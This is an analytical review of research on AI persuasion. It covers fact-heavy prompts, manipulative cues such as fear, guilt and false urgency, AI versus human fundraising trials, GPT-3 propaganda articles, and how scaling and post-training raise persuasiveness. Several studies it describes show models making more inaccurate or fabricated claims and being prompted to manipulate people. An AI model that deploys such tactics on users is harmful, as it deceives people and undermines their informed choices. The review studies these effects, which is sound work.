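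Prompts that led to more claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.76. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, the information prompt's lead over the plain prompt corresponds to between seven and eight extra claims.

The interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to almost perfect. The interval is wide largely because the calculation compares averages for eight prompts in each of four sets of conversations, which leaves few data points.

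Random assignment shows that the prompts caused the differences in persuasion. It doesn't show that the claims did, because a prompt changes more than the number of claims. Suppose that

effect of a prompt = b × claims + everything else the prompt changes,

where b is the true effect of one more claim. The slope across prompts is then

slope = b + cov(claims, everything else) / var(claims).

This equals b only if the other changes are unrelated to the number of claims. They may well be related, because a model that cites more facts may also write longer replies and sound more expert. If those changes also persuade people, the estimate of 0.30 points per claim is too high.

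Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all their conditions, which also differed in model and training, and 75% among models that commercial developers had post-trained. A second measure, how much participants felt they had learned, gave similar results. This consistency makes a chance finding less likely, but the same objection applies, since whatever makes a model seem expert could also make people feel they have learned something.

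### The cost in accuracy

A larger share of the claims was also inaccurate when models were told to use facts. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 62% of the March 2025 model's claims as accurate with the information prompt, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share rated accurate fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

False claims don't seem to explain the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the normal information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment can't show what would happen if a model made many more false claims.

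A study by Timm and colleagues, described in a survey by Noels and colleagues, found that models that made up plausible statistics during personalized debates changed more minds than standard human arguments did. The study doesn't show whether the false statistics helped, because the models also had the advantage of personalized debate. Isolating the effect of the false statistics would require a comparison with a model that used true ones in the same kind of debate.

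### Newer models and calls to action

A test of newer models did not find the same advantage for facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people. Seven models argued about two US policies, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Averaged over the models, the information prompt was no more persuasive than a plain request to persuade.

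The results varied widely between models. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17 percentage points with the plain prompt and 13 with the information prompt. In the second, GPT-5 raised it by 20 points with the plain prompt and 11 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with the information prompt (20 points compared with 17), and so did Grok 4 (14 compared with 10), though the margins of error in the second experiment are wide.

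GPT-5 was most persuasive when it chose its own techniques, which weakens the earlier evidence that models choose badly. Newer models may already supply enough facts unprompted, so that telling them to add more displaces other techniques. In these conversations, the information prompt did lead to fewer appeals to moral values.

To find out what the successful conversations had in common, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read batches of them and suggest strategies that might explain the differences. The researchers settled on ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 rated from 1 to 5 how prominent each was in 4,790 conversations. They then checked whether higher ratings went with larger changes of opinion, with opinion measured on a five-point scale.

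Calls to action had the strongest link to change, with each extra rating point associated with 0.38 points more. GPT-5 with the plain prompt scored exceptionally high on this strategy. For named sources and numbers, the figure was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero. Challenging or rebutting the listener was associated with 0.33 points less change.

Of the ten strategies, calls to action come closest to urgency. One example tells people to call their state representative this week and go to a council meeting on Tuesday. Calls to action could easily be a result of persuasion rather than its cause, because a chatbot is likely to suggest next steps to someone who is already being persuaded and to keep rebutting someone who isn't. Chen and colleagues caution that a model may change its strategy depending on how receptive the listener is. They did not randomly assign the strategies, so their results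 can't show that a call to action changes anyone's mind.

### Pressure on request

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested harsher techniques in experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read one-sided arguments on flip cards. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy.

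For half of these conversations, the prompt told the model to use manipulative cues. For the other half, it didn't mention the cues and told the model not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The researchers looked for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- "othering and maligning", such as blaming an outside group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the listener
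- raising doubts about the listener's own perception
- false promises
- social conformity pressure, which pushes someone to fit the norms of another person or a group
- false urgency or scarcity, which rushes a decision by stressing a short timeframe or a limited supply

The last two are coercive techniques related to social proof and urgency, so the study offers little evidence about the effect of mentioning a true deadline or simply saying that many neighbours have given.

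Another model detected at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the policy conversations when the prompt included an instruction to use cues, and in 8.8% when it didn't. If the cues were effective, more people should have changed their minds in the conversations with that instruction. The table shows the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the view presented to them, and the share of all participants in the policy experiments who donated.

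| Outcome | Flip cards | Model, cues not requested | Model, cues requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated after discussing a policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues compared the two kinds of conversation on four outcomes in each of the three topics. Asking for cues made a statistically significant difference in only three of the twelve comparisons. It strengthened existing preferences about investments and supplements, and led more people to switch supplements.

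Even those three results are hard to attribute to the cues, because the judge counted cues only in the policy conversations. In the health experiments, participants rated the model as less knowledgeable when it wasn't prompted to use cues (2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Without that prompt, the model may have persuaded fewer people because it was dull and unconvincing.

This study's closest test of fundraising was whether participants would donate after the policy discussion. They could give up part of a guaranteed bonus, worth $3 in the US, to a campaign group that shared their final view. They didn't know the group was fictitious. When the model was prompted to use cues, 14.7% gave to a group on its side, compared with 14.6% when it wasn't. The margin of error on the difference is about ±2.8 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The model had also been arguing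 about a policy rather than asking for money.

### Which kinds of pressure went with change

Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs where it raised doubts about their surroundings or maligned an outside group.

The analysis included only cues with more than 150 observations. The researchers describe no result for false urgency or social conformity pressure, so the study doesn't show whether either one works. Neither was among the three most common cues, and both may have been too rare to include.

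The results for fear and guilt don't show that these appeals backfire. A model may turn to fear because the listener is resisting, just as it may suggest a petition because the listener agrees. The listener's attitude would then cause both the model's choice of technique and the outcome. A printed appeal avoids this problem because its wording is fixed before anyone reads it.

The cue counts are also rough. The judge correctly labeled 95% of a set of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a harder set. The researchers didn't adjust the correlations for the number they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

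### Stories and statistics

Experiments that compare stories with statistics suggest that models persuade better with statistics. Noels and colleagues report that Teigen and colleagues found model-written arguments more persuasive when the prompt encouraged statistics rather than narrative. Sun and colleagues found that AI persuaders did better with information, while human persuaders did better with stories.

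The second finding rests on how useful people thought the persuader was, not on whether they changed their minds.

If the difference is real, credibility is one likely reason. A person can describe their own illness or visit to a village, but a chatbot has no such experiences and must borrow or invent them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the storytelling prompt asked the model to share personal experiences, which was unlikely to work well because the consent form said that participants might talk to an AI model.

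Charity appeals don't have this problem. Suppose Clearwell, the invented well charity, asks a model to write a letter about Amina's walk to fetch water. The charity signs the letter and can vouch for the story, and the reader has no reason to think about who drafted it. The chatbot experiments may therefore underestimate how persuasive a model's stories can be in print. This gives the training-text explanation only limited support, though, because stories about one person haven't reliably increased giving in appeals written by people either.

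### Opinions are not donations

Supporters of the explanation could reply that the political experiments tested the wrong task. Someone who is unsure about the minimum wage may need reasons to support it, but someone reading a fundraising letter about wells already agrees that children should have clean water and needs a reason to pay for it today. A deadline or a story may persuade this reader more than facts would. The eight prompts in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could therefore rank quite differently for donations.

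This is a good reason not to apply the political results directly to fundraising, but it isn't evidence that the techniques work there. The trials with real charities found no clear gain from deadlines and only a narrow one from social proof, and in DeepMind's study the added pressure did not increase the number of donors.

Appeals are also one-way messages, while the models in these experiments mostly held conversations, but most of the persuasive effect may not depend on conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points and that conversation added another 2.9, so the message alone produced about two-thirds of the effect.

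Tone could also matter more when the request is for money. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people found a chatbot representing UNICEF slightly more persuasive than one representing Save the Children. The researchers suggest this was partly because the Save the Children chatbot had a more forceful tone. But the charities differed too, so the experiment is only weak evidence that pressure discourages donors.

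### Clumsy use of a good technique

A prompt that names one technique may also make a model use it badly. A model told to tell stories has to tell one even when the listener has asked for a number. Suppose a story adds 4 points in 30% of conversations and subtracts 2 points in the other 70%. A model that always tells a story would lose 0.2 points on average (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2), while one that tells a story only when it helps would gain 1.2 points on average. An experiment that makes the model tell a story in every conversation would therefore wrongly suggest that stories are useless.

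Hackenburg and colleagues allow for this, concluding that facts were more persuasive than the psychological strategies "at least as implemented by current AI". The mega prompt partly answers the objection, since it let models choose and its gain was also no more than 1.37 points.

Some evidence suggests that social proof can work when it is better designed. In a study that Noels and colleagues describe, Sasaki and Inaba added a second AI to a group chat about nutrition. People changed their attitudes more when they saw this "peer" accept the first AI's advice. Watching someone be persuaded may be more convincing than being told that others agree. But this requires staging a scene, so a model could not achieve it just by imitating the wording of fundraising letters.

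The comparison with the plain prompt has another weakness, because a model told only to be persuasive may already mention what other people think, or tell a story when one fits. If it does, comparing it with the norms and storytelling prompts measures only the effect of using more of each technique. To measure a technique's full effect, researchers would have to forbid the model from using it and see how much less persuasive the model becomes.

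Noels and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues banned the model from using facts in their election experiments, its effect on voters fell by more than half. But Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a model argue worse in general, so some of the drop may come from the restriction itself rather than the lack of facts. A ban on stories or social proof would have the same problem in a long conversation.

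## Do models raise more money than human fundraisers, and is rhetoric the reason?

In the two main contests with real money, models raised more than people did. The difference was tiny for short written posts and large in live conversation. Neither contest shows that models raised more because of their rhetoric. The researchers who tested posts didn't check which techniques the posts used, and the researchers who tested conversations told the model which strategy to follow.

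### Posts for six cancer charities

In the two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg showed each participant six posts, styled as Twitter/X posts, that asked for donations to six real US cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Participants could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. They didn't know who had written which post, and the researchers rotated the charities so that a popular one wouldn't favour GPT-4.5 or the human writers.

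In the first experiment, which had 658 participants, the human writers were 16 students with academic training in behavioural science. In the second, which had 642 participants, the writers were 164 members of the US public. They were paid $1 each and competed for a $10 prize for each of the ten posts that raised the most. The researchers reused the model's posts from the first experiment in the second.

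The model and the human writers received similar instructions. They had a limit of 280 characters, could use emotionally engaging language and appeal to relatable values, had to avoid false claims, and had to include a clear call to donate now. The instructions therefore gave the model some of the know-how that it might otherwise seem to have learned from its training text, and they gave the human writers the same help. The call to donate now also added a little urgency to every post.

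In the first experiment, each model post received 14.2% of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7% for each student's post. In the second, the model's posts averaged 13.3% and the public's 10.5%. The gaps were 0.15 cents and 0.28 cents per post. At the first experiment's rates, if 1,000 people each saw one post of each kind, the model's would raise $14.20 and the student's $12.70. Who wrote a post accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in donations.

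The gaps look larger as proportions, at 12% and 27%, but those figures are hard to apply to a real campaign because both kinds of post drew on the same bonus. Suppose someone decides to give away 8 cents and sees two posts. If they give 5 cents to the better post and 3 to the other, the better one seems to have raised two-thirds more. If the posts had been equally good, each might have got 4 cents, and the total would still be 8. Every participant saw both kinds of post, so the experiments can't show whether the model's posts increased total giving or only moved money from one charity to another.

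The gap is probably real, since the researchers preregistered both experiments and found it in both. Among people who gave anything, the model's posts received 52.7% of each person's donations in the first experiment and 55.3% in the second. In the first experiment, the model's posts led the human posts by 5.3 percentage points, with an interval from 0.9 to 9.7, which only just excludes zero.

No professional fundraisers took part. The model beat the public by more than it beat the students, and the researchers suggest this may be because the students were better writers. If so, a skilled copywriter could plausibly close a gap of 0.15 cents.

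### How the model's posts differed

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg used software to compare the model's posts with the human ones on 21 measures of wording. The largest difference was in word length. If the measure follows a bell curve, the model's average post used longer words than about 98% of the human posts. It was also more positive in tone than 85% to 89% of them and used more moral language than 81% to 86%. The model's posts were harder to read and more varied in vocabulary. The two groups hardly differed in negative tone.

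Post length doesn't explain the model's lead. The model's posts averaged 36 words, between the public's 30 and the students' 38.7, but raised more than either group's.

These measures can't detect the persuasion techniques that, on the training-text explanation, models learn. "Join 4,000 neighbours who gave hope this week" and "Give hope to 4,000 neighbours this week" contain nearly the same words, but only the first uses social proof. The analysis also compares groups of posts without checking whether the posts with more moral or positive words raised more money.

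One result helps to separate the possible reasons. The writers had tailored many of the posts to a particular audience, such as young, religious, left-leaning women, and the researchers deliberately showed some of these to the wrong people. In the second experiment, participants rated the persuasiveness of the model's untailored posts at 4.94 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the human ones at 4.40. When the posts addressed the wrong audience, the model's scored 4.55 and the human ones 4.44, so the model lost most of its lead.

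A post aimed at the wrong reader is just as polished, so polish alone can't easily explain the lead in ratings. The content of the posts must matter too, though perhaps only because the model tailored its posts more heavily, so a mismatch hurt them more. The donations showed no clear pattern of this kind.

### Debaters, canvassers and a coaching tool

Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against much stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which they released in June 2026 and revised and retitled in November, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, a person or a model argued by text for a position on UK policy, and the other participant rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

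| Human persuaders | How the researchers chose them | Model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | Representative UK sample | 8.2 |
| 87 members of the public | Best performers among 1,154 in a tournament | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at a major international competition | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A UK fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The best debaters, canvassers and tournament players could win up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. When the researchers estimated each person's persuasiveness separately, none of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments exceeded the models' average.

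Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their gain of 1.0 point could easily be chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5). If the models had won with a rhetorical trick that people could copy, the coaching should have helped more.

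The coached debaters only drew level when the researchers held a model to roughly human length and speed. This was harder than it sounds, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Each day the researchers therefore set a new target,

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This matches the average length, although single messages could still run long.

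### How well does the number of facts fit?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the models' lead to the number of fact-checkable claims the models made. They report that this number accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

That figure describes 13 averages, one for each group of human or AI persuaders in the first two experiments. Averaging removes the differences between individual conversations, so the number of claims would predict the outcome of a single conversation far less well. The fit is equally good among the human groups alone (0.89), but there were only four of them, and a line often fits four points well by chance. Accurate claims alone gave a weaker fit (0.75), so false claims seem to have persuaded people too.

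The slowed-down model fits this account only partly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to 4.6. The slowed-down model made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. A model had lost 4.2 points when it was cut from 37 claims to 12, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the coached debaters should have trailed the slowed-down model by about 3.6 points.

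The debaters tied with the models while making fewer claims, so they achieved more per claim. They may have chosen better claims, explained them better or built more rapport. This is evidence against the idea that models win through better rhetoric, because a more skilled speaker should persuade more people than an opponent who offers the same number of facts. In the researchers' analysis, models had no significant advantage after accounting for the number of claims.

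In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the models led them by 6.0 points. However, people chose their own approach, so the comparison can't show how well stories would work if persuaders were assigned to use them.

### Real gifts to Save the Children

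The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants had a text conversation with either one of the firm's canvassers or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

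Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the model was more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is fairly precise (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The ratio is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, the model would be a little over twice as effective.

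Claude persuaded more people to give, by 6.0 percentage points, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. When the researchers gave them another £1 and the same choice about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they normally ask for money in person, where they can use their voice and presence, and here they had to type. They also couldn't paste in prepared text or start a reply before the other person had finished. The researchers also instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, a strategy they took from their earlier work. They therefore deserve part of the credit for Claude's success, and the experiment can't show which techniques Claude would have chosen on its own.

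Participants rated their conversation partner on seven possible reasons for giving, and Claude scored higher on all seven. Its largest leads were for helping people plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and for leading them through growing commitments (12.6 points). Its prompt called for neither technique, so Claude may have used them unprompted. But people who have just been persuaded may rate everything about the conversation more highly, as the researchers note, and nobody counted the techniques in the transcripts.

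### What each explanation predicts

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg's three explanations (fluency, moral and emotional wording, and learned techniques) and the quantity of information lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | For a post of 280 characters | For a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | The lead shrinks when someone polishes the human posts | The lead survives at human length and speed |
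| Moral and emotional wording | Posts with more of this wording raise more, whoever wrote them | Prompts that call for emotion raise more than prompts that call for facts |
| Learned techniques | The lead shrinks when someone removes deadlines, stories and mentions of other donors | The model beats people who make the same number of claims |
| Quantity of information | There is almost no lead, because nobody has room for more facts | The lead is large and disappears at human length and speed |

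The idea that models raise more because they say more best fits the broad pattern, in which they lead humans slightly in posts and by a lot in conversation. But it can't explain the lead in posts, and the two donation experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing the size of their results gives only weak evidence. The test that most directly supports this explanation, which held models to human length and speed, measured political opinions rather than donations.

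### Facts change minds, but do they raise money?

In *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a Falling Walls interview for a science competition, Kobi Hackenburg mentions the charity result and then attributes the models' advantage to how quickly they supply facts. He may be right, but the researchers didn't test this by slowing Claude down in the donation experiment.

Their earlier work gives a reason for doubt. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked UK adults to sign real petitions run by organizations such as the Woodland Trust and Save the Children. Participants signed with their name and email address. The second of two experiments compared eight prompts in conversations with 9,950 people, including a control group. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions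 but the worst way to get signatures.

With the facts prompt, the share of people who signed rose by 16.2 percentage points. It rose by 21.2 points when the model helped people plan when and how they would act, and by 20.6 points when it led them from small commitments to larger ones. Across the eight prompts, how much people felt they had learned was strongly correlated with changes in opinion (r = 0.85) but not with signing (r = −0.16).

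Correlations across only eight prompts are very imprecise. The correlation between a prompt's effect on opinion and its effect on signing was 0.18, and a standard calculation puts the true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for the facts prompt is more reliable because it compares large groups of people assigned at random. In a separate analysis, the models mostly changed the opinions of people who weren't yet supporters, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already were. Readers of a charity appeal often already support the cause, so they may not need more facts about the problem.

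Signing a petition costs nothing, so these rankings may not hold for donations. In the first petition experiment, participants also had a bonus of between 50p and £4, and could donate part of it to the organization behind the petition. The conversations raised the share they donated by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8p, although the only request in the conversations was for a signature.

Facts do seem to matter when donors choose between charities. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion* describes an experiment in which 1,949 Americans divided $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which is known for doing a lot of good per dollar. Compared with a control conversation, an evidence-based conversation with a model increased gifts to the foundation by 45.9%, and a single message from a model increased them by 28.7%. How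 much good a charity does is a question of fact, so evidence can help donors choose between charities, but it may have less influence on whether someone gives at all.

### Do learned techniques raise money?

The petition experiments give some support to the idea that models learn persuasion techniques. The most effective prompt described all the other strategies and let the model use any of them. It raised signatures by 23.7 points, whereas a similar prompt had done worse than simple facts in the group's experiments on political opinions. Being able to choose among many techniques may therefore help a model when the goal is action. However, this prompt beat the best single technique by only 2.5 points, and the researchers had supplied the list of strategies. None of the eight prompts was built around deadlines or social proof.

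When humans ask for donations, their choice of technique seems to matter little. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) had three models label the persuaders' 10,600 messages in the Persuasion for Good donation conversations, using 41 strategies grouped into 11 categories. The categories explained almost none of the variation in who donated (a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Only guilt was significantly linked to less giving, with a donation rate about 23 percentage points lower.

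The link with guilt may only mean that persuaders use guilt after a refusal. The overall figure may be low because persuaders tend to choose techniques that suit the person they are talking to, in which case each technique could be useful without standing out. Still, if some techniques worked much better than others for nearly everyone, Petrova and colleagues should have found a stronger pattern.

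How writers arrange a story may matter more than whether they tell one. The University of Colorado (2025) describes research in which the order of emotions in fundraising narratives affected donations. Liu, one of the researchers, says a sad opening builds empathy and a caring ending helps readers identify with the person asking. The team tested this on narratives that models had rewritten with human help. A model could learn such an arrangement from successful appeals, but a 36-word post has little room for it.

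Marquette Today (2024) reports on an earlier study in which Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite more than 900 GoFundMe appeals for medical bills. The rewrites generally scored higher than the originals on features linked to fundraising success. Xu, too, attributed this to training text, saying the model had read about crowdfunding projects and what successful ones have in common. The scores came from text-analysis software, not donors, so the rewrites may have looked more like successful appeals without raising any more money.

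### Fluency and emotional wording

In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues came close to testing fluency directly. They compared four kinds of fundraising letter: written by people, written by people and edited by an AI, written by an AI, and written by an AI and edited by people. All four increased donations by similar amounts. If polish were a major advantage, AI editing should have made the human letters noticeably more effective. But the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the cancer-charity posts, so polish may still help slightly.

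The letters also show that a model won't necessarily outperform human writers, and a comparison of commercial writing suggests the same. Chicago Booth describes three field trials that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran with customers of Wine Access, an online wine seller. Emails by an AI and emails by the company's own writers both increased wine purchases, and the AI's main advantage was its much lower cost. Selling wine differs from asking for donations, but these writers were professionals, unlike those in the cancer-charity experiments.

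The evidence that moral and emotional wording explains the difference comes mostly from word counts in the cancer-charity posts. The model used more of both kinds of words, but it also used longer words and a more varied vocabulary, and any of these could have produced the extra 0.15 cents. In the petition experiments, a prompt that told models to arouse empathy and moral outrage increased signatures but wasn't among the three best prompts. That is weak evidence against this explanation for conversations, and even weaker for short posts, where the model's emotional words were mostly positive.

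### Who seems to be asking

Donors in the cancer-charity and Save the Children experiments didn't know that an AI was involved. When Niu and colleagues told people that an AI had written or edited a letter, the increase in donations disappeared. The wording was the same, so a model's skill with words may matter little once readers know that an AI was involved.

Other experiments found that readers will give to an AI fundraiser if the story suits an AI. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research by Thomas Talhelm and colleagues in which 345 people read about a seriously ill girl. They then divided 100 tokens, later exchanged for money, between themselves and her. The researchers varied whether the story was in the first or third person and whether the fundraiser was introduced as a human or an AI.

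| | First person ("I") | Third person ("she") |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 tokens | 44.8 tokens |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 tokens | 74.7 tokens |

Averaged over the two ways of telling the story, the human label did slightly better (62 tokens to 57), but which way worked better depended entirely on the label. This pattern disappeared in a later experiment when the appeal described an anonymous group instead of one person.

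This is a particular problem for learning from human appeals, because nearly all the fundraising stories in a model's training text were written by people and presented as coming from people. Even a model that learned perfectly from those stories that the third person raises more money would choose the less effective version whenever it had to ask for money openly as an AI.

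## Does the skill come from pretraining or from later training?

A model can write persuasive text after pretraining alone, but later training can make it much more persuasive. In the largest experiment on this question, feedback about which replies changed people's minds helped far more than copying successful conversations. No study seems to have directly tested whether reducing the amount of persuasive writing in a model's pretraining text makes the model less persuasive.

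### A base model that wrote propaganda

The best early evidence about base models comes from a survey experiment that Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, and reported in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They tested "GPT-3 davinci", OpenAI's name for the original GPT-3, which is a base model.

The researchers collected six articles from covert Iranian or Russian propaganda campaigns. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, and had it write three new articles. They then asked 8,221 US adults whether they agreed with the articles' claims, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5%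 of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original.

Nobody edited GPT-3's articles, and the researchers discarded only those that were too short or too long. In separate comparisons, they tested how much a person could help. Agreement was 45.6% when they dropped the two of 18 articles that didn't make the intended claim, and 46.4% when they instead improved the English in the prompt. When they improved the prompt and kept only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. But they identified the best articles from the survey results, which a propagandist wouldn't have in advance, and the highest of the three scores on each topic is partly due to luck.

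The experiment is good evidence that a model can write persuasive articles without any training as an assistant. It is weaker evidence that pretraining taught GPT-3 persuasion techniques, because GPT-3 could have copied them from the sample articles in its prompt. Many of the claims were also matters of fact, which readers may believe without any persuasive technique. For example, someone who has never wondered who will pay for the wall may believe that Saudi Arabia will pay just because they read it in an article. The original articles also set a low standard, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and only 52.4% of readers thought they were well written.

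### Larger models trained on similar text

To compare base models of different sizes, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave 22 open base models the same light post-training, on 10,000 general instructions with good answers (*Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, 2024). These models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers also included two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720 messages in an experiment with 25,982 participants.

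A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 2.9 points more (1.26 × ln 10), but the gains were smaller among the largest models. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The best-fitting curve implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would move opinions by less than one point more than a model with 300 billion.

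To find out why larger models did better, the researchers gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for readable English, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect. After adjusting for this score, they found no significant link between model size and persuasiveness. Moral wording, emotional wording, message length, reading level and variety of vocabulary did not significantly predict persuasiveness either.

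This analysis was exploratory. In the 2024 preprint, the researchers wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, but in the 2025 journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, they wrote only that it "may mediate" the advantage. A model that stays on topic probably also writes better in ways that nobody measured, so the task completion score could be a proxy for other skills.

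Even so, the result counts against the idea that models become more persuasive by absorbing more rhetoric. If that were the main reason, larger models should have kept improving after they learned to write clearly and stay on topic. The lack of a link with moral and emotional wording also weakens one of Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg's alternative explanations, although a comparison of only 24 models could miss a moderate effect. The researchers didn't count deadlines, social proof or stories.

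The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the amount of training text than it seems to, because models in the same family mostly learned from the same or similar text. The main comparison was therefore between small and large models. The number of pretraining tokens was a far weaker predictor than the number of parameters.

### More compute or better post-training?

In their later experiments on political conversation, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by compute, the number of calculations used in pretraining. For the open models, their figures follow a standard approximation:

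compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Across all models without persuasion training, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with 1.59 points more persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models with the same light post-training, the gain was 1.83 points.

These gains also come mostly from larger models rather than more text. The open models in the first experiment that shared the same post-training varied about 5,000-fold in compute and 810-fold in parameters, but only about sixfold in the amount of text. Comparing Llama 3 70B with Qwen1.5 72B would better test the effect of more text, because they are nearly the same size but Llama was trained on five times as much. The comparison would still be imperfect, because different companies chose the text.

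Post-training made a larger difference than a tenfold increase in compute. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than one from August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in scale and different only in post-training, although OpenAI's methods are opaque. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 3.50 points would take roughly 160 times as much. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which the researchers believe are considerably larger.

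The March version of GPT-4o may have persuaded more people than the August version because OpenAI's later post-training taught it to give longer, more detailed answers, and not necessarily because it learned better rhetoric. The March version made many factual claims when the prompt called for them, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's.

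Ordinary post-training doesn't always matter this much. Before the 24-model experiment, the researchers ran a pilot with 2,325 people. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, each on 10,000 examples from a different public dataset, and compared them with Meta's own post-trained version. The four models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. This suggests that a little instruction training is enough to bring out whatever ability to write a short political message a model gained in pretraining. However, the three public datasets consist largely of answers by OpenAI's models, so even light training on them can pass on some of an assistant's habits.

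### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared their two ways of training for persuasion, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. In one, they trained the models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they used a reward model to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion.

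Imitation added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points and made the small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Training a model to imitate successful conversations uses the same kind of objective as pretraining. The model learns to copy everything in those conversations, including what didn't contribute to their success. Choosing only successful conversations removes less of this irrelevant material than one might expect.

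Suppose opinion change varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 3 points from the quality of the model's arguments and 15 points from differences between listeners and luck. The top tenth of conversations would then show about 27 points more opinion change than average, but only 3² / (3² + 15²), or about 4%, of that difference would come from better arguments. A model that learned to argue exactly as well as in those conversations would change opinions by only about 1 point more than average.

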